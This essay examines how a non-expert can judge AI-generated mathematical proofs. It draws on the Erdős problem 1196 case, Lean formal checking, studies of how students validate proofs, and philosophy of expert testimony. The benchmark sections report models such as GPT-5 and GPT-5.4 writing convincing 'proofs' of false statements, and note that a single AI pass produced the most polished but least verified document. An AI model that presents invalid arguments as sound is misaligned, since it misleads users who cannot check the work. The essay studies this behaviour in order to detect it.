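# Trusting AI-generated proofs when a non-expert must rely on an AI checker

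## Proofs, verdicts and certificates

A mathematical proof establishes a claim for good, provided that every step is sound. New proofs used to come from people who could normally read them. Once general-purpose AI systems began to produce proofs of open problems on request, anyone with a subscription could obtain one, including people who could not tell whether it was right.

Liam Price was in that position in April 2026. He was 23 and had studied some mathematics at college but left before finishing. His ChatGPT Pro subscription gave him access to OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Pro. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he entered a problem on an idle Monday afternoon without knowing its history. It was number 1196 on a website that collects the open questions of Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician.

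Problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no member divides another. Erdős gave each primitive set a score, the sum of 1/(a log a) over all its members a, where log is the natural logarithm. The example above scores about 0.91. The set of all primes scores about 1.64, and no primitive set scores higher, leaving aside the trivial set {1}. In 1966 Erdős and two co-authors conjectured that if every member is at least x, the score is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. According to *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), the best result before 2026 was Jared Duker Lichtman's, which had about 1.399 in place of 1.

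GPT-5.4 Pro worked for about 80 minutes on a single prompt. Price told Scientific American that the result was "what looked like a right solution", and in a forum post shared on Hacker News he called it a "one-shot (supposed) solution". Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that, by his own assessment, he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions these models give him. So he sent the text to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge who had been working through Erdős problems with him since December, and Barreto alerted specialists.

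Lichtman called the raw text "quite poor" and said it took an expert to sift through it and work out what it meant. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that he also called the argument a "Book Proof", after Erdős's notion that God keeps a book with the most elegant proof of every theorem. The idea was excellent but badly written up, and Price could see only the write-up.

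Confirmation took some weeks. Specialists read the argument and reworked it in public on the problem's forum page. Math Inc., a startup, used its AI system Gauss to write a version of the proof that a computer can check step by step. In May eight authors, among them Price, Barreto, Lichtman and the Fields medallist Terence Tao, posted a paper containing the theorem and several others proved by the same method. Alexeev and colleagues state that GPT-5.4 Pro generated the first proof and that the human authors wrote and reviewed the final ones.

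### Why one bad step is enough

A proof starts from statements that mathematicians already accept (definitions, axioms, earlier theorems) and reaches its conclusion by steps that logic permits. If the starting statements are true and every step is permitted, the conclusion must be true. If one step fails, the conclusion is no longer guaranteed, and the error may be hard to spot. An old schoolroom trick shows how this can happen. It starts with two numbers a and b that are equal and not zero.

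1. a = b.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factor both sides: (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b).
5. Divide both sides by a − b: a + b = b.
6. Since a equals b, this means 2b = b. Divide by b: 2 = 1.

The error is in line 5, which divides by a − b even though a equals b, so it divides by zero. If both letters are 1, line 4 becomes 0 × 2 = 0 × 1, which is true, but line 5 becomes 2 = 1. The other steps are valid, but the proof still fails. The bad step looks just like a good one because pupils cancel common factors all the time, which is valid unless the factor is zero. To catch the error, a reader has to know about this exception and connect line 5 with line 1.

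In this case the absurd conclusion shows that the proof is broken. The statement in Problem 1196 was plausible, because Erdős had conjectured it and Lichtman had spent years trying to prove it, so the conclusion alone would not have exposed a broken proof.

A non-expert here is someone who cannot tell by reading a proof in the field whether it is correct. This includes Price, as well as many professional mathematicians when they read a paper from a distant branch of mathematics.

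### What people mean by "verified"

When somebody announces that a proof has passed verification, they may have in mind any of several quite different events.

The easiest to get is a verdict from an AI checker, meaning a language model that reads a proof and judges it. (The AI system that produced the proof is the AI prover; the same model can do both jobs.) Quanta Magazine describes how Price feeds a chatbot's solution into a fresh instance of the chatbot, asks it to check the work, and repeats the process until he has something that looks workable. Quanta presents this as his general method and doesn't link it to problem 1196. Each round produces more prose from a language model, and one has to measure how often such verdicts are correct.

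A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a program can check every step. A program for writing and checking such proofs is called a proof assistant, and most of the recent AI results involve one called Lean. Its users write theorems and proofs as code, and Lean reports an error wherever a step doesn't follow. In Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, compares the experience to clicking a "verify" button.

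Lean's kernel, which is small compared with the rest of the program, accepts or rejects each step of a proof. As long as the kernel works correctly, everything else can be unreliable, including any AI that helped write the code. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, and people review new material before admitting it. The library lets authors use known mathematics without rebuilding it, and Marblestone connects its rapid growth with the recent interest among working mathematicians.

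The argument that 2 = 1 would fail in Lean at line 5. Mathlib's rule for cancelling a factor requires a proof that the factor isn't zero, and no such proof exists when a equals b.

Alexeev and colleagues write that Math Inc. formalised "a version of our proof", so the kernel accepted the file that Gauss produced, not the pages that Price received in April. Those pages could contain an error and the theorem would still stand, assuming that the formal statement matches the conjecture. An AI system wrote the Lean file, but the kernel's acceptance of it did not depend on an AI system's opinion. Saying that Lean verified the AI's proof, as people often do, obscures both points.

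Mathematicians who have read a proof can also accept it as correct. This is what "proved" has traditionally meant in practice, and it provides people who understand why the theorem holds, which a kernel cannot do. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Tao (2026) distinguishes generating a proof from verifying it and from what he calls digestion, which means turning the output into an exposition that fits with the earlier literature. For problem 1196, AI tools made generation and verification extremely fast, but digestion still needed slow expert attention. When he wrote the post, on 4 May, two of the paper's six main theorems had Lean proofs, and the authors had not yet submitted the paper to a journal. For the other four theorems, readers had to rely mostly on the authors' own reading.

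Human reading is the scarcest of these checks. Thomas Bloom, the Manchester mathematician who runs the Erdős problems site, told Quanta Magazine about papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read, in which an AI system produced the proof, checked it and wrote it up. In Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*, he asked of such cases, "Who's going to be able to check this?" People read the proof of Problem 1196 partly because the problem was well known and partly because the idea turned out to be short.

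Some of those readers also had ties to OpenAI, the company behind the model. The paper lists an OpenAI address for its first author, Boris Alexeev, and Barreto said in the forum that he would soon join the company. There is no sign that these ties affected anyone's judgment of the mathematics, and the other authors had good reason to protect their reputations. The ties are still one reason to value the Lean file, which a sceptic with no connection to OpenAI can download and run again.

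### Certificates and premature certificates

A certificate is anything that someone offers as a reason to accept a proof without following it. Examples include a chatbot's statement that "the proof is correct", a professor's endorsement, a file that Lean has accepted, and the label "PROVED (LEAN)" at the top of Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1196*. The same page carries a notice that nobody has verified the comments below it. The definition is deliberately broad because a non-expert receives all of these in much the same form, as permission to stop worrying, even though the evidence behind them differs enormously.

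A certificate is premature if someone issues it before anyone has done the checks that would justify it, even if the theorem is true. Suppose Price had announced on that Monday evening that his solution was verified. The conjecture was in fact provable by the method in his text, and within weeks there was good evidence for this. His announcement would still have been premature, because he had nothing at the time to distinguish his text from the many wrong proofs that read just as well.

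An unsound method can give a correct answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Striking out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. The pupil therefore had no warrant for the first answer, where a warrant is a method that would have given a different result if the answer had been wrong.

Careful reporters can avoid this mistake. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* came out while the formal check was still under way, mentioned that fact, and used the word "apparently". Barreto and Price had learned the same caution from an earlier error. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof of Erdős problem 333 and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first time a language model had on its own resolved an Erdős problem that no human had resolved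 before. A few hours later, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled the question himself. The claim of novelty was wrong, and the check they had missed was a literature search. Barreto admitted the error and said it was the second time he had made it. For problem 728, in January, he used Aristotle, an AI tool from the startup Harmonic, to certify the logic, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

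### Price's position on the Monday evening

On his own, Price could judge only that the text was about primitive sets, had the shape of a proof and ended with the statement he had asked for. The argument that 2 = 1 also has the shape of a proof. He could not have confirmed the result by testing examples either, because Problem 1196 makes a claim about every primitive set of large numbers, and there are infinitely many of those. *FrontierMath Erdos*, a benchmark of open problems, sets apart problems whose solution is a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a computer can check with little computation. It notes that most open problems ask instead for a proof of a general statement.

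Price could have asked a second AI to check the proof in a new chat and had an opinion within minutes, but he would then have had two texts he couldn't judge. Whether the second one helped him would depend on how often the checker approves wrong proofs and whether it tends to miss the same errors that the prover makes. In a similar experiment, Arb Research, a research consultancy, ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten more times, asking it not to search the internet. One participant in the forum that Bloom hosts reported, after a quick reading, that eight runs claimed success and the other two rated the conjecture as plausible. That participant could read the arguments and found several of them interesting. A non-expert would have learned that the model usually claims success on this problem, which would also be true of a model that was usually wrong about it.

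The amateur had his proof checked through a friend, Barreto, who could reach specialists, and this worked. Most people in his situation don't have such a friend. In the Hacker News thread about the case, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, one user linked to a proof that he had got from ChatGPT in 20 minutes and wished he knew enough mathematics to tell whether it worked. Someone advised him to ask the model for a version in Lean. Another user replied that a person who can't follow the proof most likely can't tell whether the Lean version states the problem he wanted to solve.

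## What a non-expert can tell by reading a proof

Price couldn't judge the text that GPT-5.4 Pro gave him, but he could read it, and most people who read a proof form some impression of whether it is correct. Deciding how much that impression is worth requires distinguishing validity from plausibility. A proof is valid, regardless of who reads it, if every step follows from earlier steps or from established mathematics. It is plausible to a particular reader if it looks valid to that reader. The argument that 2 = 1 is invalid because it divides by zero, but it is plausible up to its last line to anyone who has forgotten that this isn't allowed.

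A non-expert who reads a proof can tell how plausible it is. Researchers in mathematics education have studied how well plausibility indicates validity for more than twenty years.

### How students judge short proofs

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight undergraduates at an American state university. Four were mathematics majors, four were training to teach mathematics in secondary schools, and all were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Each student read four arguments for the theorem that if n is a positive whole number and n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Earlier students had written the arguments for a take-home test. The theorem is true, but only one of the arguments proves it.

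The valid argument, "The Real Thing", covers the two cases in which n is not a multiple of 3. If n = 3k + 1, then n² = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1. If n = 3k + 2, then n² = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1. Neither square is a multiple of 3, so n must be a multiple of 3 whenever n² is. "The Gap" goes from n² = 3x to n × n = 3x and concludes that 3 divides n without giving a reason. "The Converse" assumes the conclusion it needs, n = 3m, near the start and derives from it that n² is a multiple of 3. "Errors Galore" uses the letter n for two different numbers in one equation, among other mistakes.

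The eight students each judged four arguments. Of their 32 initial judgments, 15 were correct and 8 were wrong, and in the other 9 the student was unsure. Selden and Selden remark that the students would probably have done about as well by chance. The Converse misled the most students, with four accepting it and only two rejecting it. One student said that she "liked it" and could see it better than the rest. The students mostly checked the algebra line by line and rarely asked whether the argument as a whole went from the right assumption to the right conclusion. They also gave a lot of weight to a feeling that the text made sense.

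The interviewer, who was also the students' instructor, then asked questions to keep them thinking but never told them whether a proof was correct. By the end of a second reading, 26 of the 32 judgments were correct. So people with some training can improve a lot when somebody makes them look again. The students could also compare four versions of the same proof, which a person alone with one AI-generated proof can't do.

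Eight students from one class can't establish a reliable rate. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock gave the same four arguments and two others to 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University, and tracked their eye movements as they read.

| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
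|---|---|---|
| Errors Galore | 0 | 9 |
| The Real Thing | 7 | 11 |
| The Gap | 5 | 4 |
| The Converse | 0 | 11 |
| A calculus proof about the integral of 1/x | 6 | 11 |
| A proof about prime numbers | 0 | 8 |

Errors Galore, The Converse and the proof about prime numbers contain clear mistakes. Every mathematician rejected all three. The students accepted them 28 times out of 54, about as often as if they had guessed, although they had done well at school and had taken two semesters of proof-based courses. The two groups' total reading times did not differ significantly, so the students weren't simply skimming. But they spent 55% of their time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians' eyes moved back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock interpret as effort to work out the unstated reason linking one line to the next.

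The mathematicians split over the other three arguments, with some objecting to style and others to how much the author had left the reader to assume. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) likewise found substantial disagreement among 109 mathematicians over a single undergraduate calculus proof. Disagreement among experts doesn't explain why the students did no better than chance on the arguments that every expert rejected.

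Neither experiment tested people without mathematical training. They would probably do no better than the students, and a research proof is far longer and more technical than these arguments, most of which take up less than ten lines. The students also had a reason to be suspicious, which a chatbot user may lack, because the researchers had told them that other students wrote the four arguments about multiples of 3.

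A respected name can also make an argument more persuasive. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2009), 190 mathematicians and 194 undergraduates rated the persuasiveness of three arguments from 0 to 100, with or without the author's name. An informal argument about the digits of π gained about 8 points when readers knew that the mathematician Timothy Gowers had written it. A picture-based argument by J. E. Littlewood gained 17 points among the mathematicians but nothing among the students, many of whom had learned that a picture is not a proof. Naming the source did not raise the ratings of a formal textbook proof, or of a harder formal proof by George Pólya that 71 other mathematicians rated in a follow-up.

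Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that an author's name influences readers only if they are still uncertain after reading the argument. Their experiments measured how persuasive participants found the arguments, not how accurately they judged them, and all the participants had enough training to engage with the arguments. If the suggestion is right, non-experts should be especially open to the influence of a name, because reading resolves so little of their uncertainty.

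### Why good writing stopped being a sign

People who couldn't follow a proof used to get some information from how it was written. Mathematicians learn to write mathematics as they learn to do it, so an incompetent proof often misused terms or explained trivial points at length. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao says that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer, who would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he adds. In his view, AI answers "will always look convincing", whether they are right or wrong. Language models have learned from a huge amount of competent mathematical writing and can imitate its style even when the steps are invalid.

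Bad writing can also lead a non-expert to reject a correct proof. The first proof of Problem 1196 was badly written, and a non-expert might have thrown it away for that reason.

Good prose can hide mathematical errors. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, writes in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* (2025) that chatbots often answer her technical questions with clear arguments, which tend to be correct on standard topics but "subtly wrong at the cutting edge". Every model she had asked made the same mistake about idempotents, which are operations that have the same effect whether performed once or twice. Specialists know that the theory of idempotents works differently in weak infinite-dimensional categories, a type of structure Riehl studies, than in ordinary categories, but the models assumed it was the same. Newer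 models may get this point right.

The most polished document can even be the least checked. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 on one problem in economic theory under three arrangements: a single careful pass, a pairing with a second model that tried to refute its claims, and a team of AI agents with a reviewer. The single pass produced the most finished-looking document with the least verification, while the team's document flagged many unproven claims. The comparison covers only one problem and one operator, and Koren warns that the mathematics in the paper is itself unverified, so it shows only that this can happen. Non-experts may well mistake an admitted gap for a defect and smooth writing for a sign of quality.

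### Proofs of false statements

A convincing text would still be good evidence if AI systems seldom produced one for a false statement. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested this in *BrokenMath*. They collected problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and used a language model to turn each one into a false but believable statement. A medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined the statements and discarded the poor ones, which left 504. In one original problem, the task is to find all functions that satisfy a certain equation. In the altered version, the task is to prove that some nonzero function satisfies it, although none does.

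The researchers gave these statements to ten models and counted how often each one accepted the falsehood and "proved" it. GPT-5 did best, at 29.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.2%. On the 321 problems that called for a proof in their original form, GPT-5's rate was 38.9%. It was 21.5% where the model could solve the original problem and 47.7% where it couldn't. The higher rate on problems it couldn't solve is a concern for anyone who brings a model an open problem, which is likely to be hard. A language model classified the answers and agreed with human labels in 95% of a sample of 250.

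Those figures date from autumn 2025. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper from May about the evaluation platform MathArena, includes BrokenArXiv, a test made up of 87 false versions of claims from recent research papers. A model passes an item if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the items, GPT-5.4 passed 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 4.5%. Even the best model gave a supposed proof for more than a quarter of the false statements. This rate isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 29%, which came from competition problems rather than research claims. The jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 suggests that scores can improve quickly, and models released since May may do better again.

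*Beyond Benchmarks* reports that human judges of the models' solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow. But on BrokenArXiv, the same model offered proofs for about 62% of the false statements.

*Euston* (2026) points out that a model that answered "false" every time would get a perfect score on a test that contains only false statements. GPT-5.5 probably didn't succeed this way, since it also answered 74.1% of the questions correctly in a companion test of research problems with definite answers. But neither BrokenMath nor BrokenArXiv measures the chance that a particular AI-generated proof is wrong, which depends on how many of the statements people submit are false and how often models give bad proofs of true ones. The tests do show that the fact that a model wrote a proof is weak evidence that the statement is true.

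### Tests that need only arithmetic

A non-expert who can do arithmetic can catch some bad proofs, most simply by trying small cases. If a text claims that something holds for every whole number, one exception disproves it. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime fails at n = 40, where the formula gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. But the formula gives primes for every n from 0 to 39 (41, 43, 47, 53 and so on), so a reader who checked only those forty cases could wrongly accept the claim.

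Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, observed eight mathematicians checking proofs and found that they used examples alongside formal reasoning. Mathematicians have the advantage of knowing which examples are likely to expose an error. Several students in Selden and Selden's study said they would test a proof on an example, but few showed signs of doing so.

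Checking small cases can't expose a bad proof of a true theorem. For that, a reader can change a detail so that the theorem becomes false and see whether the argument still goes through. Replacing 3 with 4 in the theorem about multiples gives the claim that if n² is a multiple of 4, then n is a multiple of 4. This is false, because 2² is a multiple of 4 and 2 isn't. Yet The Gap still goes through word for word, from n² = 4x to n × n = 4x to the conclusion that 4 divides n. Its last step can't be sound as it stands, because it would also prove this false claim. The valid argument breaks down because it now has to deal with n = 4k + 2, whose square is 4(4k² + 4k + 1), a multiple of 4.

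Failing this test counts against the argument as written, but an expert may be able to repair it. The missing reason in The Gap is that 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. Perhaps the five mathematicians who accepted The Gap supplied this reason themselves. Passing means little, because the argument may contain a mistake unrelated to the altered detail. The reader also needs to know a false statement that closely resembles the theorem, and a non-expert will rarely know one for a research problem.

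It is often more productive to ask the AI prover which step everything else depends on, and then to try small cases of that step. The proof about prime numbers that eight of Inglis and Alcock's students accepted is a good one to practise on. It concerns primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17, and claims that there are infinitely many. The claim is true, so testing the claim itself would only reassure the reader. Slightly condensed, the argument runs:

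1. Suppose that there are only finitely many such primes, and list them all.
2. Multiply them together and add 4. Call the result a.
3. Dividing a by 4 leaves remainder 1.
4. Every number that leaves remainder 1 is divisible by a prime that also leaves remainder 1.
5. No prime on the list divides a, because each one divides the product but doesn't divide 4.
6. So a is divisible by a prime of the right kind that is missing from the list, which contradicts line 1.

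The whole proof depends on line 4, which is stated without a reason. The reader can test it on the numbers above 1 that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. The first, 5, passes because it is prime. The next, 9, fails because it is 3 × 3, and 3 leaves remainder 3. Line 4 is therefore false and the proof is invalid, although the theorem is true.

The proof's own construction produces this exception. If the list contains only 5, then a is 5 + 4 = 9. If it contains 5 and 13, then a is 69, which is 3 × 23, and both factors leave remainder 3. But if it contains 5, 13 and 17, then a is 1109, which is prime and leaves remainder 1, as line 4 requires. A reader who tried only this last list would have found that the bad step held.

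Line 4 would be true if it had "remainder 3" in both places. The numbers 7, 11 and 19 are themselves prime, and 15 = 3 × 5, 27 = 3 × 3 × 3 and 35 = 5 × 7 all have a prime factor that leaves remainder 3. This always holds, because multiplying primes that leave remainder 1 gives a number that also leaves remainder 1. But a reader can't establish that from examples alone, and without knowing the reason, would find the true and false versions equally plausible. An author who knows the true version could easily apply it to the wrong case, much as Riehl's chatbots misapplied a fact from ordinary categories.

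Another weakness of asking for the decisive step is that the answer comes from the system that may have made the mistake. It might pick out a harmless step, or defend line 4 with another fluent paragraph. The answer helps only if it is a claim the reader can test with arithmetic. In Riehl's example, the decisive step is about weak infinite-dimensional categories, which a non-expert can't test by trying a number like 9.

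## How a non-expert can judge who is reliable

When a proof step involves more than arithmetic, a non-expert can still ask whether the source of the proof, or of a verdict on it, should be believed, as people do with doctors and mechanics. Philosophers have studied when this is reasonable. Their work also applies to AI checkers, though some kinds of evidence that help in judging people work poorly for judging language models.

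### Believing on someone else's reasons

Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* with the many things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He imagines that person A has evidence for a claim, and that person B lacks it but has good reasons to believe that A has it. Hardwig argues that B can then rationally accept the claim, even if B could never gather, assess or understand A's evidence. Otherwise, the more a society knew, the less rational its members would be, because each could follow only a tiny part of what was known.

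B's reasons for trusting A are evidence that A knows what he is talking about. They don't strengthen the case for the claim itself, which is only as strong as A's evidence. B may also rely on a third person, C, who vouches for A, but the chain has to end with someone who has evidence for the claim. This condition matters when one AI system vouches for another.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a given number in it. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, told Vice in 2019 that mathematicians often don't check proofs either, although anyone with the training is supposed to be able to. A new proof might cite 20 papers, one of them containing 1,000 pages of dense reasoning, and if a respected senior figure has relied on that paper, others tend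 to assume it is right. His main example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Buzzard believes that no human, alive or dead, knows all the details of its proof, and that mathematicians accept it because "the elders have decreed that the proof is OK". He thought there was a small but real chance that some great results were wrong.

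Non-experts rely on others, as everyone does, but they have unusually little to go on when choosing whom to rely on. Hardwig thought that a layperson who asks good questions can expose only the more obvious quacks, and that asking other experts for a ranking just means relying on those experts too. When the best experts disagree, he advised suspending belief if possible.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, reports that Hardwig's 1991 paper *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* described trust in experts as "at least partially blind" and later simply as blind. Goldman resists that conclusion by looking for evidence that a layperson could use to choose between experts. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, resists it by proposing a way in which trust itself can justify a belief.

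### Two experts who disagree

In Goldman's problem, a novice gets opposite answers from two apparent experts and has no opinion of their own worth using. He compares the novice to a juror who didn't see the crime but can find out whether each of two eyewitnesses was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might similarly help a novice judge intellectual experts: the arguments they offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Someone who asks two AI checkers about a proof and gets one approval and one rejection faces the same problem.

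Most statements in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning the novice can't tell whether they are true. But he thinks the novice can learn something from how two experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman gives much less weight to quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too.

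With AI checkers, even the better of these signs is weak, because a language model can nearly always produce some reply to an objection. Exoteric statements, Goldman's term for statements a novice can check, remain useful. If a checker rejected the flawed proof about primes in the previous section and gave 9 = 3 × 3 as its reason, a non-expert could confirm that exception in seconds. An approval rarely comes with anything as easy to check, because it amounts to a claim that no such exception exists. When two checkers disagree, it therefore makes sense to look first at the rejection and see whether arithmetic can test the reason given.

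### When agreement counts

It seems natural to count heads, but Goldman shows that this can go badly wrong. A guru's thousand devoted followers all agree with him, and their agreement adds nothing to his word. To see why, suppose that X and Y both believe a claim, and that the novice has already taken X's opinion into account. By the rules of probability, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the following ratio:

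P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. If Y agrees 80% of the time when X is right but only 40% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement doubles the odds. A novice who thought the claim three times as likely to be true as false after hearing X should think it six times as likely after Y agrees, which raises its probability from 75% to about 86%.

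Goldman was arguing against a model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner that gives every opinion deserving some respect its own weight, so each of the guru's followers would count separately. The philosopher John Pollock suggested a defence of counting experts this way. He said that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice may assume that if a claim is true, one expert's believing it does not affect how likely another is to believe it. Goldman replied that this is a poor default because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third party.

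Buzzard's account of mathematics shows how honest experts can agree on a result without checking it independently. If ten papers rely on a theorem and none of their authors has read its proof, they provide no more evidence for the theorem than the word of whoever did read it. A fresh instance of the same AI model is an obvious candidate for a reflector, a checker that repeats another's judgment whether or not it is right. Models from different companies may also share errors, and only measurement can show how often they do.

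According to Goldman, Y's agreement with X can add evidence for X's conclusion in two ways. Y can reach the conclusion by a separate route, as when two scientists run different experiments. Or Y can start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and find that they fail. In both cases, Y had a real chance of disagreeing if X was wrong.

### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats degrees and professional ratings as a special form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and accept the basic facts of the field. Benchmark scores play a similar role for AI models and are easy to find, but they only indicate how a model will do on problems like those in the test. In BrokenMath, GPT-5 "proved" false statements more than twice as often when it couldn't solve the original problem as when it could. Someone who judged it by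 its results on the easier problems would trust it too much on a hard one. A high score for solving problems also doesn't show that a model is good at checking other people's solutions. A non-expert needs a checker with a low false acceptance rate, measured on proofs of similar length and difficulty.

Information about interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The developer of an AI checker wants customers and publicity, and chooses which results to announce. If the same company supplies both the prover and the checker, it benefits from an approval as the supplier of each.

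A developer's bias is a reason to discount its word, but it isn't evidence that a proof is wrong. Hardwig observes that an expert's bias matters more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument instead of accepting it. A biased announcement does less damage if the developer publishes the full proof and outsiders examine it.

### Track records

Goldman suggests that a track record may be the novice's best evidence, but he notes that novices who can't judge answers in a field may also be unable to tell whether an expert's past answers were right. He replies that a statement only experts can judge now may become one that anyone can check later. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone outside there will know. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must have some knowledge or method that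 the novice lacks, especially if there were too many possible answers to guess correctly by luck. The novice can then extend some trust to the people this expert trains or recommends.

Goldman admits that novices often can't get such records, and that jurors have no opportunity to look for them. Mathematics is harder still, because most theorems are never confirmed by an event that anyone can see, as a predicted eclipse is. Laypeople won't one day see for themselves that Erdős was right about primitive sets. They can check a mathematical claim only in special circumstances, such as when somebody finds an exception that arithmetic can confirm. So the public usually learns of a mathematician's record through prizes and appointments, which reflect other mathematicians' opinions.

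An AI checker can be judged only by its past verdicts on similar proofs whose correctness became known by other means. A record can easily look better than it is, as a large release of AI-generated proofs in October 2026 shows. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October. By the next day it had withdrawn three, because a sign error in one had invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two used.

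By OpenAI's own count, 300 of the remaining 719 results had formal proofs in Lean. Many of the other 419 may be right, but they can't yet be recorded as successes, so a success rate of 719 out of 722, or 99.6%, is not yet established. The 300 may not be typical either, because the results that were easiest to formalise may have come first. These are a prover's results, but the record of a checker that had approved all 722 would have the same gaps.

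Records also go out of date. BrokenArXiv scores improved sharply from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, so experience with one version is a poor guide to the next. Goldman could reasonably assume that good teachers pass on much of their competence to their students, but it would be rash to assume the same about successive versions of a model.

A non-expert can build a small track record for a checker by giving it some proofs with known errors, such as The Converse or the flawed proof about primes, without mentioning that anything is wrong. A checker that approves them is not worth consulting about anything harder. A checker that rejects them may still fail on a research paper, because these proofs are under ten lines long and may have been in its training data.

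### How nine mathematicians checked the unit distance proof

The alternative is to find people who can read the proof. The best-documented recent example concerns a question from 1946, when Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid does slightly better. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that, meaning that the number of pairs could never exceed n raised to a power that approaches 1 as n grows.

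OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its unreleased models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The original proof didn't give a value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, found that it could be 0.014. Nobody could check this by drawing dots, because even with Sawin's value, n^(1+δ) exceeds the plain grid's 2n only when n is greater than about 3 × 10²¹.

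OpenAI stated that external mathematicians had checked the proof, and this time their names were public. Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt, Will Sawin, Arul Shankar, Jacob Tsimerman, Victor Wang and Melanie Matchett Wood wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026). It gives their own complete proof, followed by a signed comment from each author. The mathematicians had an easier text to work from than Price's first readers, because people at OpenAI had already used Codex, the company's coding tool, to improve the model's exposition.

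The model's construction came from algebraic number theory, a field far from the geometry of points and distances. Litt writes in the companion paper that two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, asked him to check the proof because he knew some of this theory, and that he soon convinced himself it was correct. Others reworked the argument. The model had delicately balanced many prime numbers, and Sawin saw after reading the proof that a single prime was enough. The companion paper calls the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" at this point.

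The mathematicians started from the model's reasons, but they took the argument apart and rebuilt it in a simpler and somewhat more general form. This is much better evidence than nine signatures on a statement of approval, because a serious error would have been hard to miss during that work. Their agreement meets Goldman's condition because they were in a position to disagree if the model was wrong.

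It still isn't equivalent to nine separate checks. Gowers says he doesn't have the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. He writes about what it implies for AI, relying partly on the reactions of people who do understand it. Yet he is probably the best known of the nine, and OpenAI quotes him calling the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". His name was also one of those that swayed readers in the experiment by Inglis and Mejia-Ramos. A non-expert who judges by fame would give his endorsement the most weight, but it should count for less than Litt's or Sawin's on whether this proof is correct.

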